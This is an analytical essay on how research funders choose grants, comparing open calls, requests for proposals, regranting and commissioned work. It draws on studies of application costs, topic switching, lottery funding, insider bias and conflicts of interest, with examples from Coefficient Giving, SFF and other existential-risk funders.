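Suppose 1,000 people each spend one hour on an expression of interest, and the funder invites 150 of them to write a four-hour proposal. Applicants spend 1,000 + (150 × 4) = 1,600 hours in total. If all 1,000 had written the full proposal, they would have spent 4,000 hours.

The saving depends on applicants following the advice. If they each spend four hours polishing the EOI, the total is 4,600 hours, which is more than a single stage would take. An easier form may also attract more people. With 3,400 applicants and the same 150 invitations, the total would be back to 4,000 hours, though 2,400 more people would have a chance.

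Britain's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) made this change in one of its programmes in 2015. *Assessing health research grant applications* (Morgan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight rounds before the change with eight after it.

| Average per round | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 114 | 136 |
| Expert reviews needed | 423 | 208 |
| Cost of assessment | £148,908 | £105,342 |
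| Days until the round ended | 274 | 348 |

Successful applicants waited longer under the new system, but unsuccessful ones heard back after an average of 195 days, 79 days sooner than before. Reviewers had about half as much work.

Whether applicants saved time is less clear, because the costs in the table leave out their hours. The old form allowed up to 10,000 words, while the new outline allowed 4,500 and the new full proposal 15,000. NIHR expected to invite about half of applicants to the second stage, so applicants could write up to 12,000 words on average (4,500 + 0.5 × 15,000), more than before. They could presumably reuse much of the outline in the full proposal, so the work was less than the word limits suggest. But applicants save much less time when the first stage rejects only half of them than when it rejects 85 percent.

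### Why shorter forms may not reduce the work

Academic researchers spend far longer on applications than Coefficient Giving suggested. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) in March 2012. An average proposal took 34 working days of the team's time. At that rate, all 3,727 proposals took about 550 working years and cost AU$66 million in salaries, roughly 14 percent of the money available. Only 21 percent of the proposals that reviewers assessed were funded.

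Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), a survey of American astronomers and psychologists, also found no link between time spent and success. The average proposal took its lead researcher 116 hours and colleagues another 55. Extra time may still help some applicants, because experienced researchers may write good proposals quickly, which would hide any benefit that others get from taking longer.

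In Pollitt and colleagues' survey of British applicants, 80 percent said that applying had helped to sharpen their thinking. The researchers estimated that applications and reviews cost 13 percent of the money awarded, and that applicants bore 89 percent of that cost. Only 11 percent of the people they contacted responded. The calculation also leaves out the funders' own staff, so the applicants' true share is somewhat lower.

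Herbert and colleagues estimated that an EOI stage would save Australian researchers 124 working years if an EOI took a quarter as long as a full proposal and the stage eliminated 30 percent of applicants. The saving is that large only if work on the EOI counts towards the full proposal, so that each rejected applicant saves three-quarters of the work (550 × 0.3 × 0.75). If the EOI is extra work for everyone, the saving falls to about 28 years (550 × (0.3 − 0.25)).

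The NHMRC simplified its form instead, but the total time applicants spent went up. Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) reports a later study, also led by Barnett, which found that applicants spent 614 working years on proposals in 2014, compared with the same study's estimate of 574 in 2012. More applications can't fully explain the increase, because individual researchers also spent longer.

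Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, explain why this might happen. A funder can't directly see how valuable a project is, so it judges the proposal. A researcher with a good project has to write a proposal strong enough that people with weaker projects wouldn't find it worthwhile to match. The strength needed depends on what a grant is worth and how many there are, so shortening the form may just lead applicants to spend longer on each page.

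In their model, a researcher whose project has value v chooses the strength of the proposal, x, to maximise

(v₀ + v)η(x) − (1 − k)c(v, x).

Here η(x) is the chance of winning, and c(v, x) is the research the applicant gives up to write the proposal. The applicant recovers a share k of that loss because writing sharpens ideas. The remaining term, v₀, is the personal benefit of winning a grant, such as a promotion.

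A simplified example with v₀ and k set to zero shows how competition uses up value. Ten researchers have projects worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of scientific progress, and reviewers rank their proposals perfectly. If the funder makes five grants, the researcher in sixth place has a project worth 5 and would give up as much as 5 units of research to win, so each winner has to put in about 5 to stay ahead. The winning projects are worth 40 in total and the winners' proposals use up 25, which leaves a gain of 15, or 3 per grant. If there is only one grant, the runner-up's project is worth 9, so the winner puts in about 9 to win a grant for a project worth 10, which leaves a gain of 1.

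A lottery among the better proposals would reduce the waste. Suppose the top five researchers qualify and the funder picks one at random. The sixth would spend at most 1 unit on a one-in-five chance of funding a project worth 5, so each qualifier needs to spend only about 1 to stay ahead. Together they spend 5, the winning project is worth 8 on average, and the gain is 3 instead of 1. The funder no longer always picks the best project, but the applicants save more in time than the funder loses in quality.

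The personal benefits of winning a grant increase the waste. A researcher who needs a grant for promotion will work harder on the proposal, but the research the grant pays for will be no better. If these benefits are large and grants are few, science can lose more from the competition than it gains. Reviewers' mistakes can reduce the waste, because researchers have less reason to perfect a proposal if reviewers can't tell an excellent one from a very good one.

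Gross and Bergstrom did not fit their numbers to data, so a funder can't use the model to estimate how much time its own applicants waste. They also assume that applicants know the competition well, which is more plausible for a national research council than for a new call. As evidence, they cite the NHMRC's experience and a two-stage process at the US National Science Foundation that did not reduce applicants' total workload by much. But a small Australian health scheme needed only about seven days of work per application and replied in six to eight weeks, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*. Its applicants may have spent less time because the typical grant was only AU$60,000 to AU$75,000.

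This problem should have been smaller in Coefficient Giving's governance call, because the funder set no fixed number of grants and planned to support any project above its bar. Applicants still had to compete for the attention of a small staff, which gave them a reason to spend more than an hour on the EOI.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. His count rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs. He expected the field to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be at least $17 million per full-time grantmaker if there were 60 of them, or $33 million if there were 30.

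In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) that each grantmaker his organisation fails to hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. He estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He also wrote that planning new organisations and recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering proposals or renewing grants. The team could not do enough of both, so Coefficient Giving had closed the governance call.

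The Future Fund's staff-led grants took little staff time, but most of that money went to established organisations, whereas Muehlhauser was describing the creation of new ones. The term "staff-led" covers both a quick grant to a familiar charity and a months-long search for a founder.

Commenters questioned whether a lack of grantmakers was the bottleneck. One, who had sometimes evaluated applications for SFF, said its temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if this is good enough, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it isn't, SFF should stop. He named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other funders so that they don't depend on Coefficient Giving, and that others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet its funding bar.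 He said more grantmakers would help only the organisations that are waiting for its staff to look at them.

Another commenter estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and that there were perhaps 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 people, which seemed like plenty to the commenter. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low and said it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with everyone who could work in the field if they had funding. The commenter was not convinced, and argued that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

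Coefficient Giving's hiring also drew criticism. It extended its deadline because it had too few applications, but later reported receiving more than 1,500, according to a rejection email quoted in the comments. The two statements are compatible if few candidates were suitable. However, Muehlhauser acknowledged that the organisation leaves posts empty when nobody meets its standard, partly because managers have little time to supervise people. The shortage of suitable candidates therefore depends partly on how high it sets that standard.

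The most serious doubt was whether active grantmaking works. Most of the extra staff time on Muehlhauser's team would probably go into strategy and founder searches, so the case for hiring depends on how well these work. One commenter had seen no evidence that justified confidence in them. Muehlhauser reported strong success but gave no figures, and he was recruiting at the time. Coefficient Giving could help settle the question by publishing staff hours for each type of grant alongside the results. Without this data, outsiders can't tell whether the hours it moved away from the governance call are now producing more.

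### Fast Grants

The fastest well-known open call came from outside existential-risk research. In March 2020, according to Fortune (2023), Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried that the US National Institutes of Health was funding COVID-19 research too slowly. They launched Fast Grants the next month. Scientists could request $10,000 to $500,000 on a form that took no more than 30 minutes to complete, and the organisers promised an answer within two days (The Optimist Daily, 2020).

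About 4,000 applications arrived in the first week. At half an hour each, they would have taken 2,000 hours to write, about as long as eight average NHMRC proposals. The programme decided its first batch over the Easter weekend, according to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. An open call can evidently be very fast, but this one stopped taking applications in less than a week, having granted its first $12 million.

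Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports on the founders' later survey of the scientists they had funded. Of those who responded, 32 percent said the grant sped up their work by a few months, and 64 percent said the work would not have happened without it. Grantees have reason to praise their funder, and the survey didn't cover rejected applicants, some of whom may have found money elsewhere within weeks. One of the stronger examples of the grants' effect is SalivaDirect, a successful COVID-19 test from Yale, whose developers could not get timely funding from their own school of public health.

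Fast Grants had advantages that most existential-risk funders lack. It covered a single disease, so its organisers knew which experts they would need, and the projects they highlight came from established universities that already had laboratories. Among general calls for existential-risk work, Lightspeed Grants came closest to its speed. The Lightspeed form took one to two hours, and urgent applicants were promised an answer within 14 days. SFF's Speculation Grants can in principle give an answer in about a week. Such speed suits a researcher who needs another $50,000 to finish a crop model. A new centre for planning food supplies after a nuclear war would have no staff or results to check, so a funder that had to decide in two days could judge it on little except the founder's reputation.

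## Which topics does each mode reach or miss?

A topic can go unfunded because nobody proposes to study it or because no funder sees its value. Open applications are most exposed to the first problem and commissioned work to the second. A request for proposals (RFP) is partly exposed to both, because the funder has to list the topic and a suitable applicant then has to respond.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone proposes a study of food after nuclear war unprompted, and a 50 percent chance that a funder who reads the proposal sees its value. An open call then leads to a study 10 percent of the time. If the funder has a 10 percent chance of thinking of the topic itself, and then a 90 percent chance of finding a team, commissioning succeeds 9 percent of the time. If the funder issues an RFP instead, with a 60 percent chance of receiving a good bid,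 the figure is 6 percent. However, an RFP can cover many topics at once, as Open Philanthropy's did with its 21 research areas.

A funder that both took applications and commissioned work would reach the food study about 18 percent of the time if the two chances were independent. They probably aren't, since a funder that would never think of food is more likely to reject a proposal about it. Still, each mode misses some topics that another would catch.

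### How much money does it take to change a researcher's topic?

A request for proposals (RFP) helps a neglected topic only if researchers are willing to move to it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how willing biomedical scientists are to change topics, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists can propose their own projects to NIH at any time. NIH also issues targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

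NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where NIH has no active grants. Thomas Insel, who directed its mental health institute, also wanted to support risky research that might do badly when reviewers compared it with ordinary applications. NIH was therefore using these calls both to attract missing proposals and to support proposals that reviewers might undervalue.

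Myers used software to score how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, with rare subjects counting for more than common ones. He then looked at who applied. There were about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in about one pairing in 1,800. In simplified form, he estimated the chance of applying as

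a + b·p + c·s − d·n,

where p is the money in the call, s is its similarity to the scientist's past work and n is the number of rivals the scientist expects. If NIH moves a call away from someone's work by an amount Δs, it has to add (c/b)·Δs in money to keep that person equally likely to apply. The adjustment for rivals matters because a larger sum attracts more of them, which makes money look less persuasive than it is.

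Scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how similar a call was to their work than on how much money it offered. In one version of the estimate, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's work raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. Most of the effect of similarity came from very close matches. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a call in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of one at the 80th percentile.

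Myers found that a scientist would want about four times as much funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from past work, which is a small move. In his example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a closer next project than usual, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be a typical one. The virologist would want about four times as much funding to choose the HIV relative over dengue. An early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

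Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30 percent, more than NIH awards through any of its common grants. He also says that changes of this size are common, so many scientists evidently make them for other reasons. The estimate is probably best read as the price of moving someone who would otherwise not have changed direction.

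Myers also checked whether the winners did the work NIH had asked for. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget constraints. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted calls may still have more than covered their extra cost, because the scientists who pursued them were more productive.

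### Does this apply to a young field?

Switching topics should be easier in AI safety in several ways. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and the scientists Myers compared had already published about 17 papers each as first or last author. A recent graduate who takes an eight-month stipend to study AI governance has much less to give up. Biomedical scientists could also ignore a targeted NIH call and seek money for their own topic, whereas a newcomer to AI safety may have no other way to get paid for research, so a grant can determine whether they enter the field.

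Established researchers are more like NIH's scientists. They have students, collaborators and half-finished projects, which is one reason some relabelled their existing work in the 2015 call. If a biosecurity funder asked a laboratory that develops vaccines to study mirror bacteria instead, the laboratory would face many of the same difficulties as Myers's virologist. Funders in these fields should also be prepared for researchers to return to their old subjects when the money ends.

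Myers was surprised that major science agencies provide almost no money simply to help scientists change direction. Existential-risk funders already do this through training programmes such as MATS and grants for career changes, which may be cheaper than enlarging a call until specialists switch topics. No one appears to have done a study like Myers's for an existential-risk funder. Coefficient Giving could try this by comparing the earlier papers of people who answered its 2025 call with those of similar researchers who did not.

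Until someone tests this, it is safest to assume that a request for proposals works best on topics close to what people already study. Crop scientists who model drought could probably model reduced sunlight without changing their methods much, so a modest call might attract them. A funder who wanted to know how a government would ration the harvest without computers or reliable phones might have to approach a researcher directly and fund a longer move into the topic.

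### How selection by merit can narrow a field

Researchers may also propose a neglected topic and be turned down because their proposals are unlike anything the reviewers know. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the philosopher Shahar Avin used a computer simulation to study what happens when one central body chooses which projects go ahead. Avin wrote the paper at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but the model concerns science in general.

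The model represents a research topic as a grid. Each square is a possible project, similar projects lie close together, and a square's height represents the value of the result. Scientists spend two to seven years on a project and then apply to move to the most valuable square next to them. They compete with newcomers, who propose projects at random points, and about one candidate in five succeeds. After 50 simulated years, Avin adds up the value of everything the scientists have finished.

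Avin used a simulation to compare five ways of choosing projects, averaging five runs for each. In the simulation, reviewers can judge only projects within two squares of one that somebody has already started.

| Rule | Who gets the money | Long-run value on large grids |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | The most valuable projects, including those reviewers can't judge | High, but impossible in practice |
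| Peer review | The most valuable projects that reviewers can judge | Low |
| Lottery | Candidates at random | High |
| Half and half | Half by peer review, half by lottery among projects reviewers can't judge | High |
| No newcomers | The original scientists | Low |

A lottery can beat expert judgement over several rounds of funding. Suppose reviewers know that two further wheat models are worth 4 units and 3 units, but can't judge eight proposals about unfamiliar foods, one of which is worth 10 and the others 1 each. Reviewers pick the wheat model worth 4, while a lottery among all ten proposals yields 2.4 on average, so peer review does better in the first round. But the field needs each wheat model only once, so after two rounds reviewers have no familiar proposals left to fund. If the lottery funds the proposal worth 10, reviewers also learn enough to judge related projects, some of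 which may be nearly as good.

Random selection did much better than peer review on grids of 10,000 squares or more. On small grids, the choice of rule made much less difference because reviewers soon knew most of the possible projects. Avin thinks a subject as broad as new cancer therapies has at least 10,000 possible projects. An open application on any existential risk might have as many, but an RFP on whether fisheries could replace lost harvests would not, so the case for a lottery is weaker for the RFP.

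The results also depend on how far reviewers can see. Avin set this distance at two squares, drawing on work by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers scored proposals highest when about half the key terms were new to the literature. Scores fell steeply once more than 70 percent were new. When Avin let reviewers see further, peer review improved relative to a pure lottery, but the half-and-half rule still did better than peer review alone when reviewers could see four or five squares.

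Avin made a project's value change over time in three ways. A finished project is worth nothing to the next person who tries it, a major discovery lowers the value of similar projects, and it also creates valuable new projects elsewhere on the grid. These changes favour whoever looks far from past successes. With all three changes, even perfect foresight did no better than the lottery on large grids, because a project that was valuable when it won a grant could have lost much of that value by the time it finished. With only the first change, perfect foresight did better than the lottery.

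Avin also assumes that every scientist is equally able and completes every project, which is far from true of applicants to an open call. A lottery among all the Future Fund's applications would mostly have paid for projects that had little to do with its goals. A lottery among applications that have passed a basic check is easier to defend, and New Zealand's Health Research Council was trying one when Avin wrote. He says his results don't extend to funders who choose people rather than projects, so they don't apply to invited support.

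The most doubtful assumption in Avin's model, when applied to existential-risk research, is that newcomers spread evenly over the grid. In the model, someone eventually proposes almost everything, so a topic goes unfunded only if the funder turns it down. Real applicants choose topics based on their training, their friends and what funders are known to like. If nine in ten applicants want to study AI, a lottery will give about nine in ten of its grants to AI. A funder that wants a wider range of topics has to attract different applicants or commission the missing work, though Avin did not model commissioning.

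Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealised model, but his result supports the modest step of reserving some money for proposals that reviewers find hard to judge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does something similar when it lets one Recommender direct money to a project that the others don't understand.

### Where one open round's money went

SFF let applicants choose their own subjects in 2025, and about 86 percent of the money it recommended was for AI.

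| Cause | Best estimate | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% | $28.2–30.6 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% | $2.3–2.9 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.16 million | 0.5% | $0.03–0.29 million |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | 6% | $1.3–2.9 million |

These figures come from an outside analyst who looked briefly at the websites of 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two causes. The low end of each range counts only grants to organisations the analyst was confident worked mainly on that cause. The high end adds the full grant of every other organisation that worked on it at all, and the best estimate is the midpoint. The midpoint is arbitrary, but AI's share would be 82 percent even at the low end. The analyst considered only work from the previous two years, because many organisations had recently moved into AI.

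Biosecurity's share depended on very few decisions. The low estimate of $2.254 million is the sum of two recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, $1.5 million for SecureDNA and $754,000 for SecureBio, both paid to the charity SecureBio. The six Recommenders on the Main Track gave these projects about 15 percent of the money they allocated, which made up all but $77,000 of the total. The six on the other two tracks, which the fund had set up around concerns about AI, gave them about 0.5 percent. The choice of evaluators can therefore favour some subjects in an open round, even though people may apply on any subject.

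SFF does not publish rejected applications by topic, so the list doesn't show whether other risks got little money because few people applied or because Recommenders preferred AI. For food after a nuclear war, a lack of proposals was not the obstacle, because the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters applied. The round recommended $30,000 for it, less than the $40,000 a Speculator had already awarded, so the evaluators added no money. They may have doubted the topic, the organisation or its need for more money.

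Other open calls have been less concentrated. The Future Fund's call produced about as many grants on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe as on AI. SFF's earlier rounds may also have been broader. The analyst had the impression that they gave more to nuclear risk and to preparing for disasters of any kind, but had not studied those years as closely.

### When the main funder leaves

No mode of choosing grants protects researchers when a funder leaves their subject, because the funder stops considering applications about it as well as commissioning studies. For example, the American MacArthur Foundation, which had been the largest private funder of work on nuclear policy, decided in 2021 to end its nuclear programme.

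Other funders' open application forms are only a partial substitute. EA Funds, for example, supports nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. A shortage of funders can also reinforce itself. Researchers who can't find money move to other subjects and send fewer proposals, and funders may then conclude that little is worth supporting. A funder could test that conclusion by issuing a small RFP and seeing who applies.

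Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund while applicants to its call on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning were waiting for replies. It had told them to expect a reply within six to eight weeks, but it announced the closure before then and gave no reason in its notice. The call had offered $8 million to $10 million in total, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years.

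Applicants could try elsewhere, but few other funders were likely to have that much money for the subject. In 2025, for example, SFF had recommended $750,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus, which was less than a tenth of the smallest total Coefficient Giving had planned. The closure also came after the call had encouraged people to design projects they might not otherwise have considered. If Coefficient Giving had commissioned the work instead, fewer people would have prepared plans in vain, but the field would have lost the same funder. With the applicants' permission, Coefficient Giving could pass the unfunded proposals to other donors, as the Long-Term Future Fund did when it closed.

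## Who gets the money under each mode?

Much of the selection happens before anyone compares projects, because only people who apply can get money from an open call, and only people the funder thinks of can get a commission.

Suppose 1,000 researchers could do good work on a subject, and 100 of them are insiders who already know the people who fund it. If 80 percent of the insiders hear of an open call and half of those apply, the funder receives 40 applications from insiders. If 10 percent of the other 900 hear of it and a fifth of those apply, the funder receives 18 from outsiders. Insiders are a tenth of the capable researchers but 69 percent of the applicants, so they would win about 69 percent of the grants even if the funder chose among applicants at random.

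| Mode | How a researcher comes to be considered | Who is easily missed |
|---|---|---|
| Open application | Hears of the call and has a plan to propose | People outside the funder's usual audience |
| RFP | Hears of the call and works near a listed topic | People whose subject or method isn't listed |
| Regranting | Knows a regrantor, or a regrantor reads their work | People without such contacts |
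| Commissioned work | Staff know them or ask someone who does | Anyone outside the staff's network |

### Hearing of a call and knowing how to answer it

University research offices can bring a call to academics who have never heard of the funder. The University of Southern California's research office, for example, listed the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as a source of money for projects that help AI serve fairness and freedom. But the office listed faculty as eligible to lead projects, so a postdoctoral researcher there might conclude that she can't apply.

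Publicity alone doesn't attract outsiders. The Future Fund's Twitter campaign brought in few of the founders it wanted. Applicants also need to know what evaluators are looking for. A Recommender in SFF's $9.6 million round of late 2021 wrote that people with connections understood this better and were more likely to apply. The Recommenders could also judge them faster, because somebody already had an opinion of them. Usually one person investigated each organisation, for a few hours at most. More than half of the money went to organisations that advertised their links to effective altruism in the titles of their applications, although SFF is not part of that movement.

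The same Recommender explained why applicants could get more by asking for more. By default, the software assumed that the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the largest amount an applicant could use. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 points and the round stops funding an applicant when the next dollar is worth 5. An applicant who asks for the $200,000 she needs then gets only $100,000, while one who makes a credible case for $400,000 gets $200,000. SFF was planning to let Recommenders enter any declining curve, which would let them correct for this.

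Coefficient Giving opened its AI governance call to anyone in any country and particularly encouraged women and people of colour to apply. For research projects, however, it wanted a leader with a record of high-quality work and generally preferred applicants who worked with an established institution, such as a think tank or academic laboratory. It would consider people without a record if their project was especially promising and well defined, and it suggested that they name expert advisers. That suggestion helps only newcomers who already know an expert.

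In the call, Coefficient Giving also asked for "reasoning transparency", which means showing how confident you are in a claim and why, and for applicants who are "scope sensitive", which means caring about problems in proportion to their size. Both phrases are common in effective altruism. A political scientist may do both without knowing either phrase, and so may not think to show it in her application. Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with its outlook on AI would probably improve their odds, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its staff.

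In October 2024, Coefficient Giving announced that it had more applications than its staff could handle and would reject some that it would previously have considered further. Reviewers with less time probably rely more on familiar names and institutions, though the funder has published nothing that would let outsiders check this. It advised earlier grantees to contact the staff member who had handled their last grant, because that person might direct them to a process other than the public form.

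Contacts matter later too, when grantmakers check references. *What's wrong with grantmaking* lists "How strongly do people they've worked with endorse them?" among its questions about an applicant. An outsider can have excellent references, but a grantmaker who doesn't know the referees can't easily tell whether they praise everyone.

### Who can afford to wait?

A round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes about six to eight months, and the money arrives after the fund announces its recommendations. A researcher who needs $4,000 a month to live on would have to find $24,000 to $32,000 to cover the wait. Speculation Grants reduce this problem, since most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. But an independent researcher must already have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying, which is easier for someone who knows which charities offer fiscal sponsorship.

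The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers matching pledges that pay out only as applicants raise money elsewhere, which favours applicants who already have other donors over new groups with none. In 2025, SFF's software rated applicants higher if they accepted pledges, because it factored in the outside money they would have to raise. FAR AI accepted a pledge of up to $719,000 at 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise nearly $2.9 million to collect the full amount. SFF hopes that pledges will make organisations more independent and encourage other donors.

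Commissioned researchers don't have to compete while living on savings, but only people the funder approaches get this benefit.

### How one grant leads to another

Funders that ask for a track record tend to favour people who have already won grants. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied how a first grant affects a researcher's later funding, using review scores and funding decisions for recent PhDs who had applied to a large Dutch grant programme. The winners as a whole were probably better researchers to begin with, so the study compared applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it. Reviewers had rated both groups almost equally, so any large difference in their later funding probably came from winning or losing.

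Over the next eight years, the narrow winners accumulated more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers. The study found no evidence that this was because the first grant had helped them achieve more. Having won a grant seemed to be an advantage in itself. Part of the gap also arose because the losers applied for other grants less often.

These results show that a list of past grants can exaggerate how much better one researcher is than another. A small difference in one reviewer's score might decide who gets the first grant, and the next funder sees only who got it. Track records may still help funders tell strong applicants from weak ones, since these results concern only people near the cut-off.

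The effect could be stronger in existential-risk research, where the same funder may decide on both the first grant and the second. It could also be weaker, because a grantmaker considering a renewal has seen the work and doesn't have to rely on the earlier grant as a sign of quality. Nobody appears to have tested this. An open call gives the funder a list of applicants who narrowly missed, whom it can invite to reapply. A commission may leave no such list, because staff may have considered only one candidate.

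### Do grantmakers come from too small a circle?

Jason Green-Lowe argued on the EA Forum in 2025 that AI safety grantmakers come almost entirely from effective altruism and know little about how other foundations work. He checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff who handled AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), SFF and a smaller funder, Macroscopic Ventures. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. One person had run fundraising at mainstream organisations for a decade, and three had worked at ordinary nonprofits for a few years.

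Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft and says that none of their corrections changed his main point, but his count covers only people working on AI safety. He acknowledges that Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at Longview, spent ten years making nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation. The count is also less informative about SFF, where temporary Recommenders do most of the choosing. Those named for 2025 included the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face. The charge better fits Open Philanthropy and Longview, whose permanent staff investigate grants.

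He also had a personal stake. According to his MATS staff profile, *Jason Green-Lowe*, he had led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. All five funders had declined to support it, and it had shut down for lack of money. He published some of the rejections, which contained no scores. Open Philanthropy wrote that the centre's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups, but did not specify how high the bar was.

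Green-Lowe believes this shared background affects who gets funded. By his estimate, the grantmaking teams had four people with a research background for every political advocate, and the field of US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. These ratios could also arise without grantmakers preferring people like themselves. If the field attracted researchers first, funders would have hired from among them and received most of their applications from them.

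Green-Lowe proposes hiring more political advocates and experienced grantmakers, and publishing scoring rules. He had spent five years helping about 30 US counties choose homelessness services, under rules that gave a project up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Publishing such rules lets applicants learn what a funder wants without knowing anyone who works there. An LTFF manager told him that no well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe responded with a list of foundations that did.

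The usual defence is that AI safety work is hard to judge without years of contact with the field. For example, a grantmaker who reads a proposal to detect deception in an AI model needs to know what others have tried and whether any developer would use the result. Long experience matters even more when staff look for projects themselves. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving had not received good applications for many critical gaps. A newcomer from a traditional foundation might run an application process well but still not notice those gaps or know whom to call about them.

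Green-Lowe suggested that experienced grantmakers could check budgets, management and targets, while part-time advisers judged the science. Another participant in the discussion thought hiring was the harder problem, because few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers and worries about self-dealing keep salaries down.

The defence is a convincing reason to employ some insiders but a much weaker reason to employ almost nobody else. Years of reading AI safety papers don't teach someone how to judge a lobbying campaign, and insiders, like newcomers, can miss applicants because they don't know the right people.

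### When evaluators work in the field they fund

People who know a field well often have friends, colleagues or employers in it. Two of SFF's six Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received one of the round's largest recommendations.

In the 2021 round, Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on them. A Recommender with a conflict could not direct money to the applicant and stayed out of the discussion except to answer questions about it. If SFF applied the same rules in 2025, neither Bourgon nor Soares could have funded MIRI. Almost all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track, which is consistent with this. We can't tell from the totals whether the Freedom Track's Recommenders were more generous because two of MIRI's leaders were in the same round.

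Recusal can also hurt a good applicant. The 2021 Recommender had to recuse himself from one organisation's application and thought this cost it a fair amount of money. The S-process directs money through whoever is most enthusiastic, so an applicant loses a lot if its strongest supporter is recused. But he found that other Recommenders often made up the difference.

A draft LTFF policy relied mainly on disclosure. Managers had to withdraw if they were in a romantic relationship with the applicant or had been within the past year, but few other conflicts required it. One argument for this was that when the only manager who knows an applicant withdraws, the others must either trust that manager's opinion anyway or pass up the grant. One reader suggested secret votes, so that managers could more easily oppose a grant to a colleague's friend. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*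 also covers how the funder discloses and resolves conflicts when it investigates grants.

Three of SFF's twelve Recommenders in 2025 chose to stay anonymous, including two of the six on the Main Track. SFF may have handled their conflicts of interest properly, but outsiders can't check this by comparing those three people's affiliations with the organisations they funded.

Recusal rules don't remove the bias of someone who prefers one kind of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deals with this in its Freedom and Fairness Tracks by choosing people who hold particular values. SFF's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) explains that some values have come to seem left-wing or right-wing, so a panel that needs broad agreement may neglect them even if everyone would benefit. SFF calls a society fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and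 free when people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power.

The Fairness Track funded three projects that the other evaluators did not: the AI & Democracy Foundation, Angelina Wang's laboratory at Cornell, and a collaboration with a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley. Together they received $506,000, or 28 percent of what the track recommended.

The drawback is that a few people can influence a track for years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists six Recommenders by name. All three on the specialised tracks, two for freedom and one for fairness, returned to the same tracks in 2025. None of the three from the Main Track is named as a Recommender for 2025.

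### Should regrantors stay anonymous?

Readers of the Future Fund's June 2022 update argued over its decision to hide its regrantors' names. One wanted a list of regrantors by subject, so that applicants could contact someone interested in their work. Others feared that applicants would study a regrantor's blog and design projects to please them. Anonymity would also protect regrantors' friendships, because a regrantor whose budget is public may suspect that every new acquaintance wants money. One reader knew someone who had left grantmaking partly because of the flattery.

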